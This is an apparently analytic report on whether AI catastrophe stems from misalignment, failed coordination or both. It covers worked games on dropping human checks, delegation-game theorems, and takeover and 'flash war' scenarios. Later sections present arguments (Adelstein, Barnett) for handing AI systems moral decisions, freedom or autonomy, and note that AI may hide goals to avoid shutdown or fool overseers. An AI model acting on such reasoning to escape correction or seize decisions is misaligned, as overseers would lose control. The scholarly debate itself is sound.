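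Shulman then asked what their leaders would know if alignment worked well enough that a leader's own AI system wouldn't blatantly lie about an approaching catastrophe. The AI would tell the leader that an unregulated race was likely to kill everyone, including the leader. Inside each country, AI advisers could help the government catch a company whose systems were trying to overthrow it. A handful of powers could agree to slow down, and they are rich enough to spend heavily on safety and still stay ahead of smaller rivals. Shulman compared this to avoiding nuclear war, which leaders do to save their own lives, rather than to cutting emissions for the good of the whole world.

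He gave two ways this could go wrong. AI might let tiny firms or countries match the superpowers before the superpowers could prevent it. Or the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks despite good advice, though he thought they probably wouldn't. He still believed that reasonably effective one-to-one alignment would remove most of the risk.

Critch replied that the change might be too gradual to bring the leaders together. But a capable adviser should be good at spotting slow trends. A president could ask where the economy would be in 30 years if nothing changed, and an honest system would answer.

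Another reader described a harder case, in which nobody lies and no leader means to gamble. Two countries let AI systems make most of their military decisions. The systems are good at almost everything except bargaining under threat. Each persuades its leaders that a public commitment to instant retaliation will keep the peace. Something triggers the commitments, and the war moves too fast for people to intervene. Shulman doubted that leaders would irreversibly trust such incompetent systems, and said that AI this powerful should be able to forecast the danger. The reader replied that leaders might assume a system that outperformed people in many fields would do so in this one too, and might deploy it early to keep up with a rival. Shulman's argument therefore requires AI advisers to be skilled as well as loyal.

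Shulman's argument also applies better to leaders than to everyone else. The leaders he describes act because they would otherwise die. They would have less reason to act if they expected their citizens to lose influence while they kept their own. In a discussion of gradual disempowerment, one commenter noted that governments still do too little about climate change despite years of scientific consensus.

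### Asking aligned systems to design the cooperation

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of alignment, suggested that cooperation might not need a separate solution. If people can build a system that does what its principal wants, they can ask it to design systems that cooperate well, even if it cooperates poorly itself. She added that systems would have a reason to make themselves more cooperative if they saw even a small chance that their rivals would do the same.

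The two appliance firms show why a small chance could be enough. Compared with both dropping their monthly reviews, each board is £10 million better off if both keep them and £10 million worse off if only it does. Suppose one firm's system commits to keeping the review only if the other firm's system has made the same commitment. If the other system hasn't, both firms drop the review, as they would have done anyway. If it has, each gains £10 million. A 5% chance of that gain is worth £500,000, and the commitment costs nothing.

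The commitment costs nothing only if each system can check the other. If the rival fakes its commitment and passes inspection, the honest firm is the only one to keep its review, and it loses £10 million. If there is a 5% chance that the rival is sincere, the commitment is worth making only if a fake would pass inspection less than about 5.3% of the time.

Critch replied that he wasn't calling for a new kind of research. He asked Kosoy to point to one decision in his stories that proved a system was badly misaligned, and offered to explain how a highly aligned system might have made the same decision. He also doubted that systems that bargained well over production would bargain as well over human values.

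Another reader gave a more precise example of Critch's worry. Two systems each give 90% weight to human values and 10% to controlling resources, and their developers have trained them to settle into strategies that neither can improve on alone. The only such outcome could be a ruthless fight over resources that makes the Earth uninhabitable. The same reader doubted that advanced systems would behave this way if they planned by predicting what people would approve of, since people wouldn't approve of this. Bargaining skill should also improve with general ability. But another commenter thought bargaining was partly a philosophical problem, so a system could be safe and capable in most ways and still be bad at it.

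Kosoy called her own claim plausible and said it needed more research. She accepted that systems aligned with different people might trap one another in an outcome worse for all of them. She also expected that aligned systems would have to compete with unaligned ones already in use. She suspected that safety would always reduce performance somewhat, and concluded that aligned systems would need a significant head start. But somebody would have to hold the unaligned systems back to provide that head start, before there were aligned systems to help. Shulman also thought that the more important coordination problems would come earlier, between the people developing AI.

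### Who owns the machines

Tom Davidson, who researches how AI could concentrate power, gave a similar reply in 2025 to the paper on gradual disempowerment by Kulveit and colleagues. In what he called very rough notes, posted after a couple of days' work on the paper, he found the idea a useful way to look at familiar risks, but thought that its most convincing versions either relied on misaligned AI or ended with a few people in charge.

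Davidson began by arguing that people may stop earning wages, but some will still own companies and machines. If AI systems aren't paid, all income goes to human owners. If they are paid, their pay may fall to roughly the cost of running them because it is so easy to make more of them, and governments can tax whatever is left over. Competition doesn't force owners to give up their property either, because an owner can tell an AI system to make as much money as possible without oversight and still own the proceeds.

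This is a strong argument that not everyone would become poor, but it offers little reassurance about people who own nothing. Davidson agreed that wealth would probably become very concentrated. He suggested that the state could tax AI, give everyone a sum to invest, and let them spend only the interest. Their income then wouldn't depend on the government renewing it every year.

He made a similar argument about culture. AI might produce most of what people read and watch, but people with money would still choose what to consume. People exploited by AI would visibly do badly, and others would copy those who were flourishing. He admitted that this was not guaranteed. His reasoning also relies on the argument about ownership, since people without money have little influence over what the market supplies.

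As for the state, Davidson couldn't see how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the AI companies would lose control if alignment were solved. They would want truthful AI and could get it, and it would warn them. Because they are few and deal with each other repeatedly, they could more easily punish cheating and keep a bargain. At worst, he imagined, they could wait in a bunker while their AI systems competed, then take control of whatever the systems had won. He guessed that scenarios in which everyone loses power despite solved alignment were about a tenth as likely as a catastrophe caused by misalignment or extreme power concentration.

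Davidson also doubted that AI would stay moderately misaligned for long. Gradual disempowerment makes most sense as a separate danger if AI systems serve people badly but aren't plotting against them. While it unfolded, people could have millions of AI systems work on alignment for years, each thinking more than 100 times as fast as a person. Systems loyal enough to make real progress would produce more loyal successors, which would make further progress, but if the systems were disloyal enough to sabotage the work, the danger would be an ordinary AI takeover.

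A third possibility is that alignment needs constant repair. In a scenario published by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, agents drift away from their developers' aims, and the developers adjust the training until their lie detectors stop going off. But the agents' memories keep getting longer, which puts them in situations their training didn't cover, and they drift again. The scenario is fiction, so it isn't evidence that drift will happen, but it does show how alignment could stay middling even if developers worked hard on it. Davidson also allowed that alignment might get harder as AI systems became more intelligent and took on more complicated work.

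He then tried to make the best case for the view he was criticising. He imagined about 20 leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries and hundreds of smaller firms selling AI products. Companies gain a large advantage from AI systems that are misaligned but don't seek power. People adopt beliefs that justify using these systems, such as that it's fine for an AI to pursue its own tastes, that AI is humanity's rightful successor, or that what happens in 20 years doesn't matter. Eventually, anyone who wants to compete has to use systems that keep more than 99% of what they produce for their own purposes.

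This version has hundreds of leaders who don't expect to die, so they have less reason to make a deal than Shulman's presidents. They also can't check each other's AI. One country's AI would have to inspect all of the other's code and training data, and the other country won't allow that because nobody has verified the inspecting AI either. The same problem would undermine the appliance firms' conditional commitments. Davidson concluded that the danger was coherent but that change on this scale was unlikely, partly because cultures often change when an older generation dies, and in this scenario the older generation doesn't die.

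Davidson also considered a scenario in which alignment is solved. In this scenario, companies know how to build truthful AI but don't sell it, because customers prefer flattery and honest systems make the companies look bad. Governments want systems that justify what they are already doing. When disaster approaches, no adviser warns anyone. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, though still not very likely. AI has to be accurate wherever customers can check it, and he thought that accuracy might carry over to other subjects. Companies' own staff would also have strong reasons to want honest systems. But the warnings that Shulman and Davidson count on would come from AI systems that someone has to choose to make honest, and solving alignment would let developers do that without giving them a reason to.

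## The case that it takes both failures

In 2021, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah drafted one comment on both Critch's production web and Christiano's story about sensors and auditors. He found the two stories quite similar and thought both were reasonable descriptions of a way things could go wrong. Critch put more weight on poor coordination and Christiano on misalignment, but each story contained both. Shah thought that if people eliminated either failure, or made it much less bad, neither story would be very plausible any more. Critch replied that he agreed.

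Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* supports the view that it takes both failures. In the story, the United States won't stop its new factories unless China does too. With a working agreement, the two countries could have paused and investigated, and there would have been much less to investigate if the machines had been honest.

Critch and Christiano also nearly agreed when they summed up their views. Critch wrote that "failing to cooperate on alignment is the problem," rather than cooperation itself, and that solving it takes skill at both cooperation and alignment. Christiano answered that they were broadly on the same page. He thought people are more likely to end up with aligned AI if they know more about how to align it, or if they get better at agreeing to favour aligned systems over others. Shulman, who sided with Christiano about the production web, thought competitive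 pressure was the main reason anyone would give badly aligned systems enough freedom to cause a catastrophe.

If that is right, the question of which failure is the cause may have no single answer. Suppose a lorry with worn brakes slides down an icy hill into a shop. It would have stopped if the brakes had been good or the road had been dry. The haulage company could truthfully blame the ice, and the council the brakes.

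A reader of Critch's post quoted a puzzle by the researcher Katja Grace that is similarly hard to classify. Business owners like Bob let AI systems plan their strategy, and the systems eventually put all the resources in the universe into thriving twenty-first-century businesses. The systems' own values win, which looks like misalignment. But Bob chose this knowingly, because he preferred it to a glorious human future in which his business did less well, so it also looks like misuse. And the people who built the technology or wrote the laws may never have meant to leave that decision to Bob.

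### Two companies and their human checks

A small game makes the combination easier to see. It is an invented illustration with invented numbers, and nobody in the debate proposed it.

Two companies each let an AI system run their business, and each decides whether to keep human checks on it. A company that drops its checks while its rival keeps them takes business worth *a* from the rival. If both drop them, neither gains an edge. Every time a company drops its checks, this also does harm *h* to both companies, perhaps because the unchecked system damages a market or a river that they share. Let *a* be £3 million and *h* £2.5 million. Each company then faces these results, in millions of pounds:

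| | Rival keeps its checks | Rival drops its checks |
|---|---|---|
| **Company keeps its checks** | 0 | −3 − 2.5 = −5.5 |
| **Company drops its checks** | 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 | −2.5 − 2.5 = −5 |

Whatever the rival does, a company is 0.5 better off if it drops its checks. So both drop them, and each loses 5. In general, both companies drop their checks whenever *a* is greater than *h*, and each then loses 2*h*.

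The harm is *h* = *m* + *k*, where *m* is the part that comes from misalignment and *k* is the part that obedient systems would cause anyway. Here *m* is 2 and *k* is 0.5.

An obedient system can still do harm. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) give a fictional example in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*. On a Friday evening in 2027, three rival reservation systems in San Francisco make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking, and pricing systems react to demand that doesn't exist. Fully booked restaurants have empty tables, and hundreds of people can't get dinner, though every system has met its objective. Trivedi and colleagues conclude that a system can match its specification perfectly and still make things worse among other systems that adapt to it. Alignment in Christiano's sense requires more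 than meeting a specification, though, and a system that was trying to get its user dinner might have noticed that phantom bookings were ruining the evening for everyone. Trivedi and colleagues also mention pricing algorithms that learn, without communicating explicitly, to charge more than a competitive market would allow. That harm falls on customers while the companies earn more, so it wouldn't count towards *k*.

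Removing either failure reduces the companies' losses. If the systems become perfectly aligned, *m* falls to 0 and *h* to 0.5. The companies still drop their checks, since 3 is more than 0.5, but each loses only 1 instead of 5. If instead the systems stay as they are and a regulator fines any company that drops its checks, the fine has to exceed the 0.5 that a company gains by dropping them, so £600,000 is enough. Both companies then keep their checks, and nobody pays the fine or loses anything.

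Solving alignment saves each company 4, and stopping the race saves each company 5. These savings add up to 9, although each company had only 5 to lose, because most of the loss requires both failures. Removing either failure prevents that part of the loss, so the sum counts it twice.

One way to force an answer is the Shapley value, which Critch mentioned when he tried to say what "mostly because of" should mean. It averages what each factor adds over all the orders in which the factors could arrive. In this game, misalignment without a race does no harm, because both companies keep their checks. In a race without misalignment, each company loses 1. So misalignment adds 0 if it comes before the race and 4 if it comes after, which averages 2. The race adds 1 if it comes before misalignment and 5 if it comes after, which averages 3. The shares now add up to 5, and the race's share is slightly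 larger only because obedient systems do some harm. If *k* were 0, the shares would be equal.

### How progress on alignment can make things worse

Suppose the systems start out worse, with *m* at 3.5, so that *h* is 4. Neither company drops its checks, because the harm to itself would be greater than the £3 million it could take from its rival. Then researchers improve alignment until *h* is 2.5. The harm is now less than the £3 million, so both companies drop their checks and end up worse off than before, even though the systems are safer.

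| Alignment | Harm *h* = *m* + *k* | What the companies do | Loss to each | Fine that would stop the race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 3.5 + 0.5 = 4 | Keep their checks | 0 | None needed |
| Better | 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 | Drop their checks | 5 | More than 0.5 |
| Perfect | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | Drop their checks | 1 | More than 2.5 |

When alignment is poor, companies need no agreement to keep human checks because they are afraid of their own systems. As alignment improves, they lose that fear although most of the danger remains. With perfect alignment, the race does little damage but is hardest to stop, because the fine for breaking an agreement has to be five times as large as before. An agreement would be easiest to enforce while companies still had something to fear from dropping the checks.

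Critch thought real companies deploy AI once its reliability passes some threshold, rather than waiting until it is as reliable as it could be. By default, he expected that threshold to be the reliability needed to keep or increase the company's competitive advantage, which could be far below what a world economy would need to preserve human life. He and Christiano never settled how alignment research affects when companies deploy AI, and Critch noted that nondisclosure agreements cover much of the information about companies' plans.

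The game assumes that the two companies are identical, choose once and at the same time, and know exactly how large *a* and *h* are. It assumes that the regulator can tell who has dropped their checks. It also assumes that all the harm falls on the two companies, so it can't show who would suffer in a real case.

Dropping checks also creates no value in this game and only moves business from one company to the other. Suppose it saved each company £2 million in salaries and delays. With perfect alignment, both companies would drop their checks and end up £1 million ahead. With *h* at 2.5, each would still lose £3 million.

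The result also depends on there being only two companies. When *h* is 4, a company that drops its checks does 8 of harm and bears half of it. If ten companies shared the 8 equally, each would bear only 0.8. If a company still gained 3 by dropping its checks, all ten would drop them, and each would lose 8. So a company's fear of its own system is a much weaker protection in a crowded industry, or wherever most of the harm falls on other people.

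Finally, the game assumes that human checks work. If AI systems can fool the people who check them, as they do by the end of Christiano's story, both companies suffer from misalignment even if they keep their checks. In that case misalignment is enough by itself, and Shah's remark no longer holds.

### Delegation games

The game above is about whether to hand over control. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) studies what happens after the handover. In its model, each principal has one delegate, the delegates make all the choices, and the principals live with the results.

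Their example has two self-driving cars, each with one passenger. Each car can take the autobahn, which is worth 6 to it, or the beachfront road, which is worth 2. Congestion reduces each car's payoff by 3 if both take the autobahn and by 2 if both take the beachfront. Each car does better on the autobahn whatever the other does, so both take it and get 3 each. If they tossed a coin for the autobahn instead, one would get 6 and the other 2, so each could expect 4.

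Cars may also pursue goals that their passengers don't share. Sourbut and colleagues call it a control problem when a delegate doesn't do what its principal wants, and a cooperation problem when delegates fail to work well together. Each problem can come from differing aims or a lack of skill, so they have four things to measure.

Individual alignment measures how similar a delegate's preferences are to its principal's, from 0 (exactly opposite) to 1 (identical). If the passenger prefers a view of the sea but the car optimizes only for speed, the score is below 1.

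Individual capability measures how well a delegate pursues its own preferences, given what the others are doing. If the other car is on the beachfront, the autobahn is worth 6 and the beachfront 0. A car that picks the autobahn three times out of four averages 4.5 out of a possible 6, so its capability is 0.75.

Collective alignment measures how close the delegates' preferences are to those of an imaginary delegate who cares only about the welfare of the whole group. It is 1 only if the delegates all have the same preferences. The two cars can't score 1, because each prefers to have the autobahn to itself.

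Collective capability measures how much of the available gain from cooperation the delegates achieve. If the delegates act selfishly but without mistakes, the cars average 3, and the best they could do together is 4. A pair that averages 3.5 achieves half the possible gain and scores 0.5. The score is the same whether they do it through messages, promises, customs or a traffic authority.

Sourbut and colleagues proved that these measures can vary independently. If you fix any three of them, you can find a game that gives the fourth any value you choose. The case of the divorcing couple's lawyers fits this result.

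### Perfect control and a near-total loss

One of their results, Lemma 2, shows how bad things can get even with perfectly loyal and competent delegates. The proof uses the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players would both gain by cooperating but each does better by betraying the other. A player who betrays a cooperating partner gets 1, the best possible result, and the partner gets 0, the worst. If both cooperate, they average 1 − *x*/2, and if both betray each other, they average *x*/2, where *x* can be as small as you like.

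If *x* is 0.02, the delegates get 0.01 when they could have had 0.99, so their principals lose 98% of the range between the worst and best results. Both delegates have the same preferences as their principals, and neither makes a mistake. Mutual betrayal is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which neither delegate can gain by changing its choice alone.

It isn't enough for the delegates to want almost the same thing, either. Sourbut and colleagues show this with the Traveller's Dilemma, in which an airline loses two identical suitcases and asks each passenger to name a value. It pays both the lower figure, with a small bonus for whoever claimed less and a small penalty for whoever claimed more. Both passengers want high claims, but each does slightly better by going just below the other, so two perfect reasoners undercut each other until both make the lowest claim allowed.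 If the range of possible claims grows while the bonus stays small, the passengers' interests become nearly identical, yet the share of the available money they lose approaches 100%. Delegates also need skill at cooperating, which collective capability measures.

These results show that such games exist, not that they are common or that AI systems would face one when the stakes were high. A "near-total" loss is also relative to what is at stake in the game, so it would be minor if two delegates were only booking a restaurant.

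### What the theorem adds together

The main result, Theorem 1, puts a ceiling on how much the principals can lose compared with the best total they could have had. With slightly simplified notation, it is

loss ≤ (*C*/*n*) × Σ *s* (1 − IA) + *r* × [(*w*₀ − *w*ε) + (1 − CC)(*w*⋆ − *w*₀)] + *R*

The first sum is the loss from misalignment. For each of the *n* principals, it multiplies the shortfall in individual alignment (1 − IA) by *s*, the strength of that principal's preferences. So a misaligned delegate adds more to the loss when its principal cares a lot about the result. *C* is a constant that depends on how one measures the distance between two sets of preferences.

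The gap *w*₀ − *w*ε is the loss caused by the delegates' individual mistakes. It is the difference between the worst equilibrium that flawless delegates could reach and the worst one that delegates of their actual ability could reach. This loss can be much larger than the mistakes themselves. Sourbut and colleagues construct a game in which flawless delegates reach the best possible outcome, but slightly careless ones can settle on an outcome barely better than the worst. Once one delegate has made the bad choice, the other gains almost nothing by making the good one, so slight carelessness is enough to keep both making the bad choice. They note that many games are much more forgiving.

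The next part is the loss from failing to cooperate. *w*⋆ is the best total the delegates could achieve together, and (1 − CC) is the fraction of the possible gain that they miss. For a pair of loyal, competent cars with a collective capability of 0.5, the loss is half the difference between 4 and 3, or 0.5 per passenger.

The factor *r* converts the delegates' welfare into the principals', and *R* covers cases where no single conversion is right. Suppose one passenger is going to an urgent operation and the other to lunch, but their cars want the autobahn equally strongly. The cars might cooperate perfectly and send the patient along the beach. Neither passenger could do better without the other doing worse, but their total welfare would be lower than it could have been. *R* disappears if the conversion rate is the same for everyone or if the delegates all want the same thing.

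Collective alignment also limits how good the best available outcome is. In the example, each car would ideally get 6, but the best average the two cars can reach is 4. Better driving can't close that gap, because two cars can't each have the autobahn to themselves.

Sourbut and colleagues conclude that solving all four problems is, in general, both necessary and sufficient for good outcomes. This is nearly the opposite of Shah's remark that fixing either failure would be enough to make the disaster unlikely. The two claims are compatible if they are about losses of different sizes. Shah was judging stories in which people lose everything. In the game of the two companies, perfect alignment cuts the loss from 5 to 1. The result is still imperfect, as Sourbut and colleagues would expect, but most of the damage is gone, as Shah would expect. How much damage remains depends on *k*, the harm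 that obedient delegates do.

The theorem doesn't determine how large *k* is in the real world. The principals in a delegation game have already handed over every decision, so the model also leaves out how misalignment might make them hesitate or how a rival might hurry them, as the two companies illustrate. Sourbut and colleagues suggest extending the model to principals who can also act.

Sourbut and colleagues tested their results on randomly generated games. They varied one of their four measures at a time from 0 to 1 and set the others to 0.9. For each value they generated 25 games with about ten possible outcomes and recorded how well the principals did on average. The principals did better as each measure rose. Alignment mattered more than capability, which they attributed to coordination being easy in such small games. The overall pattern held in games with up to 1,000 outcomes and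 with other fixed values, though the ceiling from the theorem became less precise. The tests covered only strategies without randomness, because no practical method finds all the others.

This does not support Christiano's side, because Sourbut and colleagues drew the preferences at random, whereas companies that compete for the same customers have preferences that conflict systematically. The simulations show that all four measures matter on average, but not which is most likely to fail in a race.

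### Loyal delegates that start a war

The strongest challenge to the idea that disaster takes both failures is a case where obedient delegates cause enormous harm. A reader proposed one in the 2021 discussion, a "flash war" that begins after two loyal AI systems persuade their governments to commit to instant retaliation. The reader blamed the war on the systems' incompetence at bargaining and on structural problems, such as each side's lasting uncertainty about how far the other would go.

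Individual alignment is high in this story, and collective capability is very low. Each government adopts the policy believing it is good, even if its rival makes it hurry, so this isn't quite a coordination failure either, at least at the start.

The game of the two companies can represent this if the players are wrong about *h*. Suppose the real harm is 4, but both companies believe it is 2. If they knew the real harm, both would keep their human checks. Instead they drop them, and each loses 8. Neither perfect loyalty nor a well-behaved rival would have corrected their estimate.

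Shulman replied that AI trusted with so much should be able to correct it. He accepted that bargaining problems could still lead to mutual destruction, but said this shouldn't be very surprising on average. The systems should give calibrated forecasts, so wars they gave a 10% chance would happen about one time in ten. A government that learned from its system that *h* was 4 would keep its checks.

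The reader was less sure, and pointed out that governments had trusted overconfident military bureaucracies before. Once a war had begun, leaders might be able in principle to take back control but not want to, because the systems would seem better at fighting it and pausing could be dangerous. And if leaders did judge their systems correctly, earlier research on cooperation between AI systems might be the reason, since it could supply realistic simulations and tools for inspecting how a system reasons about its rivals.

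The work on delegation games gives this reply some support. Sourbut and colleagues tried to estimate their four measures from samples of play and found alignment far easier to infer than capability. They point out that watching delegates only when they act alone doesn't show how well they would do together. A government could have years of evidence that its system plans supply routes very well without any evidence of how it would bargain with a rival's system in a crisis.

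Another commenter agreed with Shulman's comparison to nuclear deterrence. He argued that leaders who ignored a series of worsening warnings about AI would be like an imaginary United States and Soviet Union that used nuclear weapons in every war where they offered a temporary advantage. The real countries had many near misses and no nuclear war, which he took as a sign of strong pressure against the worst outcomes. But in one near miss, in 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that his computer's warning of an American attack was false and didn't report it as real. If a country committed to instant retaliation by an AI system, no person would be there to make that judgment.

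## The case that handing over power need not be a failure

So far this report has treated the directors of the appliance firm as losers once an AI system makes all their decisions. Davidson, in criticizing the paper on gradual disempowerment, argued that giving AI control could be better. He wrote that people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that well-aligned AI could be much better than them in every respect, so refusing it control might be a grave mistake. He compared leaving people in charge to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions.

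He added that handing over could increase people's effective control. Someone who wants a working knee is more likely to get one by letting a surgeon operate than by operating on it themselves. That depends on the surgeon wanting what the patient wants, and Davidson accepted that good alignment requires more than an AI system that isn't trying to kill everyone.

### Letting AI make the moral decisions

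Matthew Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog (2026), goes much further in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*. He was a visiting scholar at Forethought, a research organisation, when he wrote the essay, which argues that in the best future AI makes most high-stakes decisions, including moral ones. Developers can try to make an AI system virtuous, whereas people evolved without any such aim. AI could also be better at hard practical questions, such as how to share out resources in space without wasting them on a race, and could make decisions when events move too fast for a committee. Adelstein suspects that Claude, if it were coherent enough for the job, would already decide better than most presidents. He bases this on how reasonable AI models sound when asked about important questions, which is weak evidence of how they would govern while people were trying to deceive them.

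He doesn't want AI that simply copies present human values. Almost every past society tolerated slavery, pointless wars or torture, and he thinks it would be suspicious if ours were the first to have made no terrible mistakes. He thinks ours may include indifference to the suffering of wild animals and, in future, to digital minds (conscious beings that run on computers). So he wants AI systems that reason carefully about ethics and change their values when they find good arguments.

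Some of these mistakes could be enormous, because philosophers still disagree about basic questions. Totalists think a population is better the more welfare it contains. Critical-level theorists think an extra life improves the world only if its welfare is above some threshold. Suppose the same resources could support either 1,000 billion people at welfare 1 or 1 billion people at welfare 10, and the threshold is 5. In billions, a totalist scores the first world at 1,000 and the second at 10, so on that view choosing the second wastes 99% of the possible value. A critical-level theorist scores the first world at −4,000 and the second at 5.

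Adelstein guesses that a world run on a sensible compromise between moral theories would have less than a tenth of the value of a world run on the correct one, and that a world nobody steers towards any moral goal would have less than a tenth of the value of the compromise world. If there is no correct theory, he wants AI to act like a parliament in which each theory gets seats in proportion to the number of people who would support it after careful reflection. One reader on Forethought's site doubted that anyone has the data to allocate the seats, writing that people keep telling him why he voted for Brexit and that they are all wrong.

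Adelstein wouldn't hand over most decisions to today's systems. He wants strong evidence that the AI isn't secretly working against people, and he wants its preferences to be stable and change only for good reasons. It should also have made good low-stakes decisions, perhaps by running a company, and then advised people on high-stakes ones for a while. To check that it is good at ethics, he suggests asking professional philosophers whether it is better than the best of them. But the philosophers might not be able to tell, because ethics has no equivalent of losing to a stronger chess player. Adelstein discussed this difficulty with Fin Moorhouse in a Forethought interview.

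### Lock-in, power grabs and human vetoes

A handover might fix an AI system's values permanently. Adelstein answers that people have also locked in harmful institutions for very long periods. He doesn't see why it is safer to leave power with people, who might pass it to AI later, than to give it to AI, which might pass it back. But while people hold power they can still change their minds, and after a handover they would depend on the AI changing its mind. Adelstein partly accepts this. He would train AI systems to be wary of lock-in, and if the handover came early, he would ideally let people take power back through a legal process like a constitutional convention.

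He also argues that human values will change beyond recognition over long periods unless somebody freezes them. He compares freezing them to the ancient Egyptians imposing their values on everyone since. Without deliberate reflection, the values that survive will be those that spread best. Refusing to hand over power is therefore not enough to prevent an alien future. As a compromise, he proposes letting people run the solar system as they like while reflective AI decides what to do with the rest of the universe.

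To prevent power grabs, Adelstein would stop any AI system that serves a single company or state from gaining too much power. Alternatively, governments could act only on plans that the leading AI companies' systems all agreed on, while investigators watched for collusion. A reader on Forethought's site replied that whoever can rewrite an AI system's mind could make it virtuous until the handover and then seize control of it. If digital minds could vote, the powerful could also create as many loyal voters as they needed. Adelstein responded that AI under the sway of a corporation wouldn't be virtuous. That doesn't answer the objection, because the reader was describing a virtuous system that somebody changes after the handover. Preventing that would take good security as well as good character.

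Adelstein rejects a permanent arrangement in which AI advises and people decide. For a time, a chess player with a computer could beat a stronger computer, but giving a beginner a veto over the moves of Magnus Carlsen, one of the strongest players in history, would not improve his play. People also ignore moral advice. Those who conclude that eating meat is wrong rarely stop eating it, and the mistakes left for AI to correct would be the ones people least wanted to correct.

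The comparison with chess is incomplete, though, because Carlsen and the beginner agree on what counts as winning. Directors who veto a plan may be wrong about how to make money, but they may also object to making it that way.

### Giving AI systems something to lose

Davidson and Adelstein both want alignment before any large handover. In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Matthew Barnett (2024) expects AI systems whose goals differ from ours to appear before any AI is strong enough to take over the world. He argues that such systems have good reason to hide their goals if their owners can shut them down or modify them at will, but could pursue those goals openly if they could own property, sign contracts and go to court.

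Barnett imagines an AI system of roughly human ability that only wants to make paperclips. If it committed theft or fraud, it could be shut down, and then it would make none. If the law let it earn money and buy a factory, it would do better by trading. Barnett cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that rational opponents go to war because bargaining fails, not simply because they want different things.

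One commenter replied that a system allowed to own property might still want to do something else the law forbids, such as releasing a pandemic that would make it richer. Suppose, for illustration, that it owns £100 million and could double that by secretly causing a pandemic, with a 40% chance of getting caught and losing everything. Its expected wealth would then be £120 million, so it would go ahead. If the chance of getting caught were above 50%, it would do better to obey the law. A system that owned nothing would have less to lose and might take the risk even if it were much more likely to be caught. So property can make crime less attractive, but only if criminals are likely to be caught. Barnett thought that legal rights and technical controls should go together.

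The commenter added that bargaining might not help either, because an AI system could demand money not to release the pandemic, then demand more five minutes later. Barnett's argument is also strongest for systems that can't defeat the police. Once they can, the law gives them much less reason to behave, and by then they might own a great deal.

Barnett isn't sure that this last outcome would be a disaster. In *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* (2025), he questioned the usual assumption that the main goal should be to keep people from losing power to AI. He thinks that if AI systems have minds as sophisticated as ours, it may be arbitrary to put human preferences first. Takeover by delegation would then be partly a change in who shares power, and people might have a smaller share but still live better than they do now.

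### When it pays to delegate

In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026) asked when a principal should delegate without being sure of the delegate's aims or abilities. People often do this, for example when they let a financial adviser manage their savings because she knows more than they do, although they would rather not pay her fees. Whether to delegate depends on how closely the delegate's aims match the principal's, how accurate its beliefs are, and its "reach", the range of problems and options open to it.

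The most demanding case is universal delegation, in which the principal is willing to hand over any decision at all. Suppose the delegate has exactly the same aims as the principal. Kevin Dorst and colleagues proved in 2021 that universal delegation then makes sense only if

E[*X* | the delegate expects *X* to be at least *t*] ≥ *t*

for every quantity *X* and every threshold *t*. If the directors learn that the system expects a new factory to earn at least £5 million, they must expect at least £5 million too. They must be equally ready to accept its expectations about everything else.

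Herrmann and colleagues prove a second condition for universal delegation when the aims may differ. If the principal would still prefer one option to another after learning exactly what the delegate believes and wants, the delegate must prefer it too. Otherwise somebody could construct a choice in which that disagreement mattered, and she would regret delegating it. Both results assume that principal and delegate have consistent beliefs and preferences. AI systems may not, and Herrmann and colleagues think this only makes universal delegation harder to justify.

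Delegating one kind of decision is much easier to justify. Suppose suppliers offer the appliance firm 100 contracts a year, half of which would each earn it £100,000 and half of which would each lose it the same amount. The directors judge 60% of contracts correctly, so they sign 30 good ones and 20 bad ones and make £1 million. An AI system that shared their aims and judged 95% correctly would make £4.5 million.

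Now suppose the system is badly misaligned. Half the suppliers use software from the system's developer, and the system signs everything they offer, good or bad. Those contracts earn nothing overall, but the other half still bring in £2.25 million, more than twice what the directors would make without the system. Judging contracts themselves would earn them more only if the system favoured more than about 78% of suppliers.

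Then the developer offers to buy the firm for £50 million less than it is worth. The directors would refuse, but the system would accept. That one sale would cost them as much as they had gained from 40 years of better contracts.

Reach can also make up for misalignment. In an example from Herrmann and colleagues, Alice and Bob choose whether to open boxes that contain gains or losses. They have the same beliefs, and both open a box only if they expect not to lose by it. Alice gets one of three boxes at random and can expect about 0.67. Bob can also reach two boxes that never contain a loss, and he can expect 1.9. Alice should therefore let Bob act for her, even for a fee of up to about 1.2. But reach can also do harm, because an AI system that can manipulate people or negotiate for huge stakes may put its principal in situations she would never have faced otherwise.

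The results suggest how a sensible board could end up in a dangerous position. It might let an AI system handle contracts this year, hiring next year and takeover offers the year after, and each step might be worthwhile on its own. Eventually the system would make every decision, which would require near-perfect alignment. To avoid this, the board would have to consider at each step what the system could do with all its powers combined.

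The second condition is also a problem for Adelstein. He expects reflective AI to recommend drastic changes that most people would still reject after hearing the reasons. By their own standards, those people shouldn't hand over the decision. Adelstein replies that you have reason to do what you would want if you were wiser, just as you have reason not to drink poison even if you don't know it's poison. According to an AI-generated critique of the essay that a reader posted on Forethought's site, learning about the poison doesn't change the drinker's aim, since she wanted to live all along, but moral reflection might change the aim itself. Adelstein's reply therefore works best for people who already want to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be. He thinks most people who believe in moral facts are like this.

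### Deferring while people keep the long-run choices

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* makes a more reluctant case. As AI improves, keeping decisions away from it becomes uncompetitive, and eventually people can't contain it. AI systems would then do nearly all the work of building their successors, handling outside dangers such as rival AI projects, and choosing a strategy. In Kokotajlo's terms, this would be both a trust handoff and a decision handoff.

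The systems must not scheme, that is, secretly work against people while appearing to cooperate. They have to do good work on problems whose answers nobody can check, and make sensible decisions without quick feedback. They also have to accept correction and shutdown by a human-run group or institution, and hand back whatever influence and resources they gather. People still decide how to govern the Earth in the long run and what to do with the rest of the universe.

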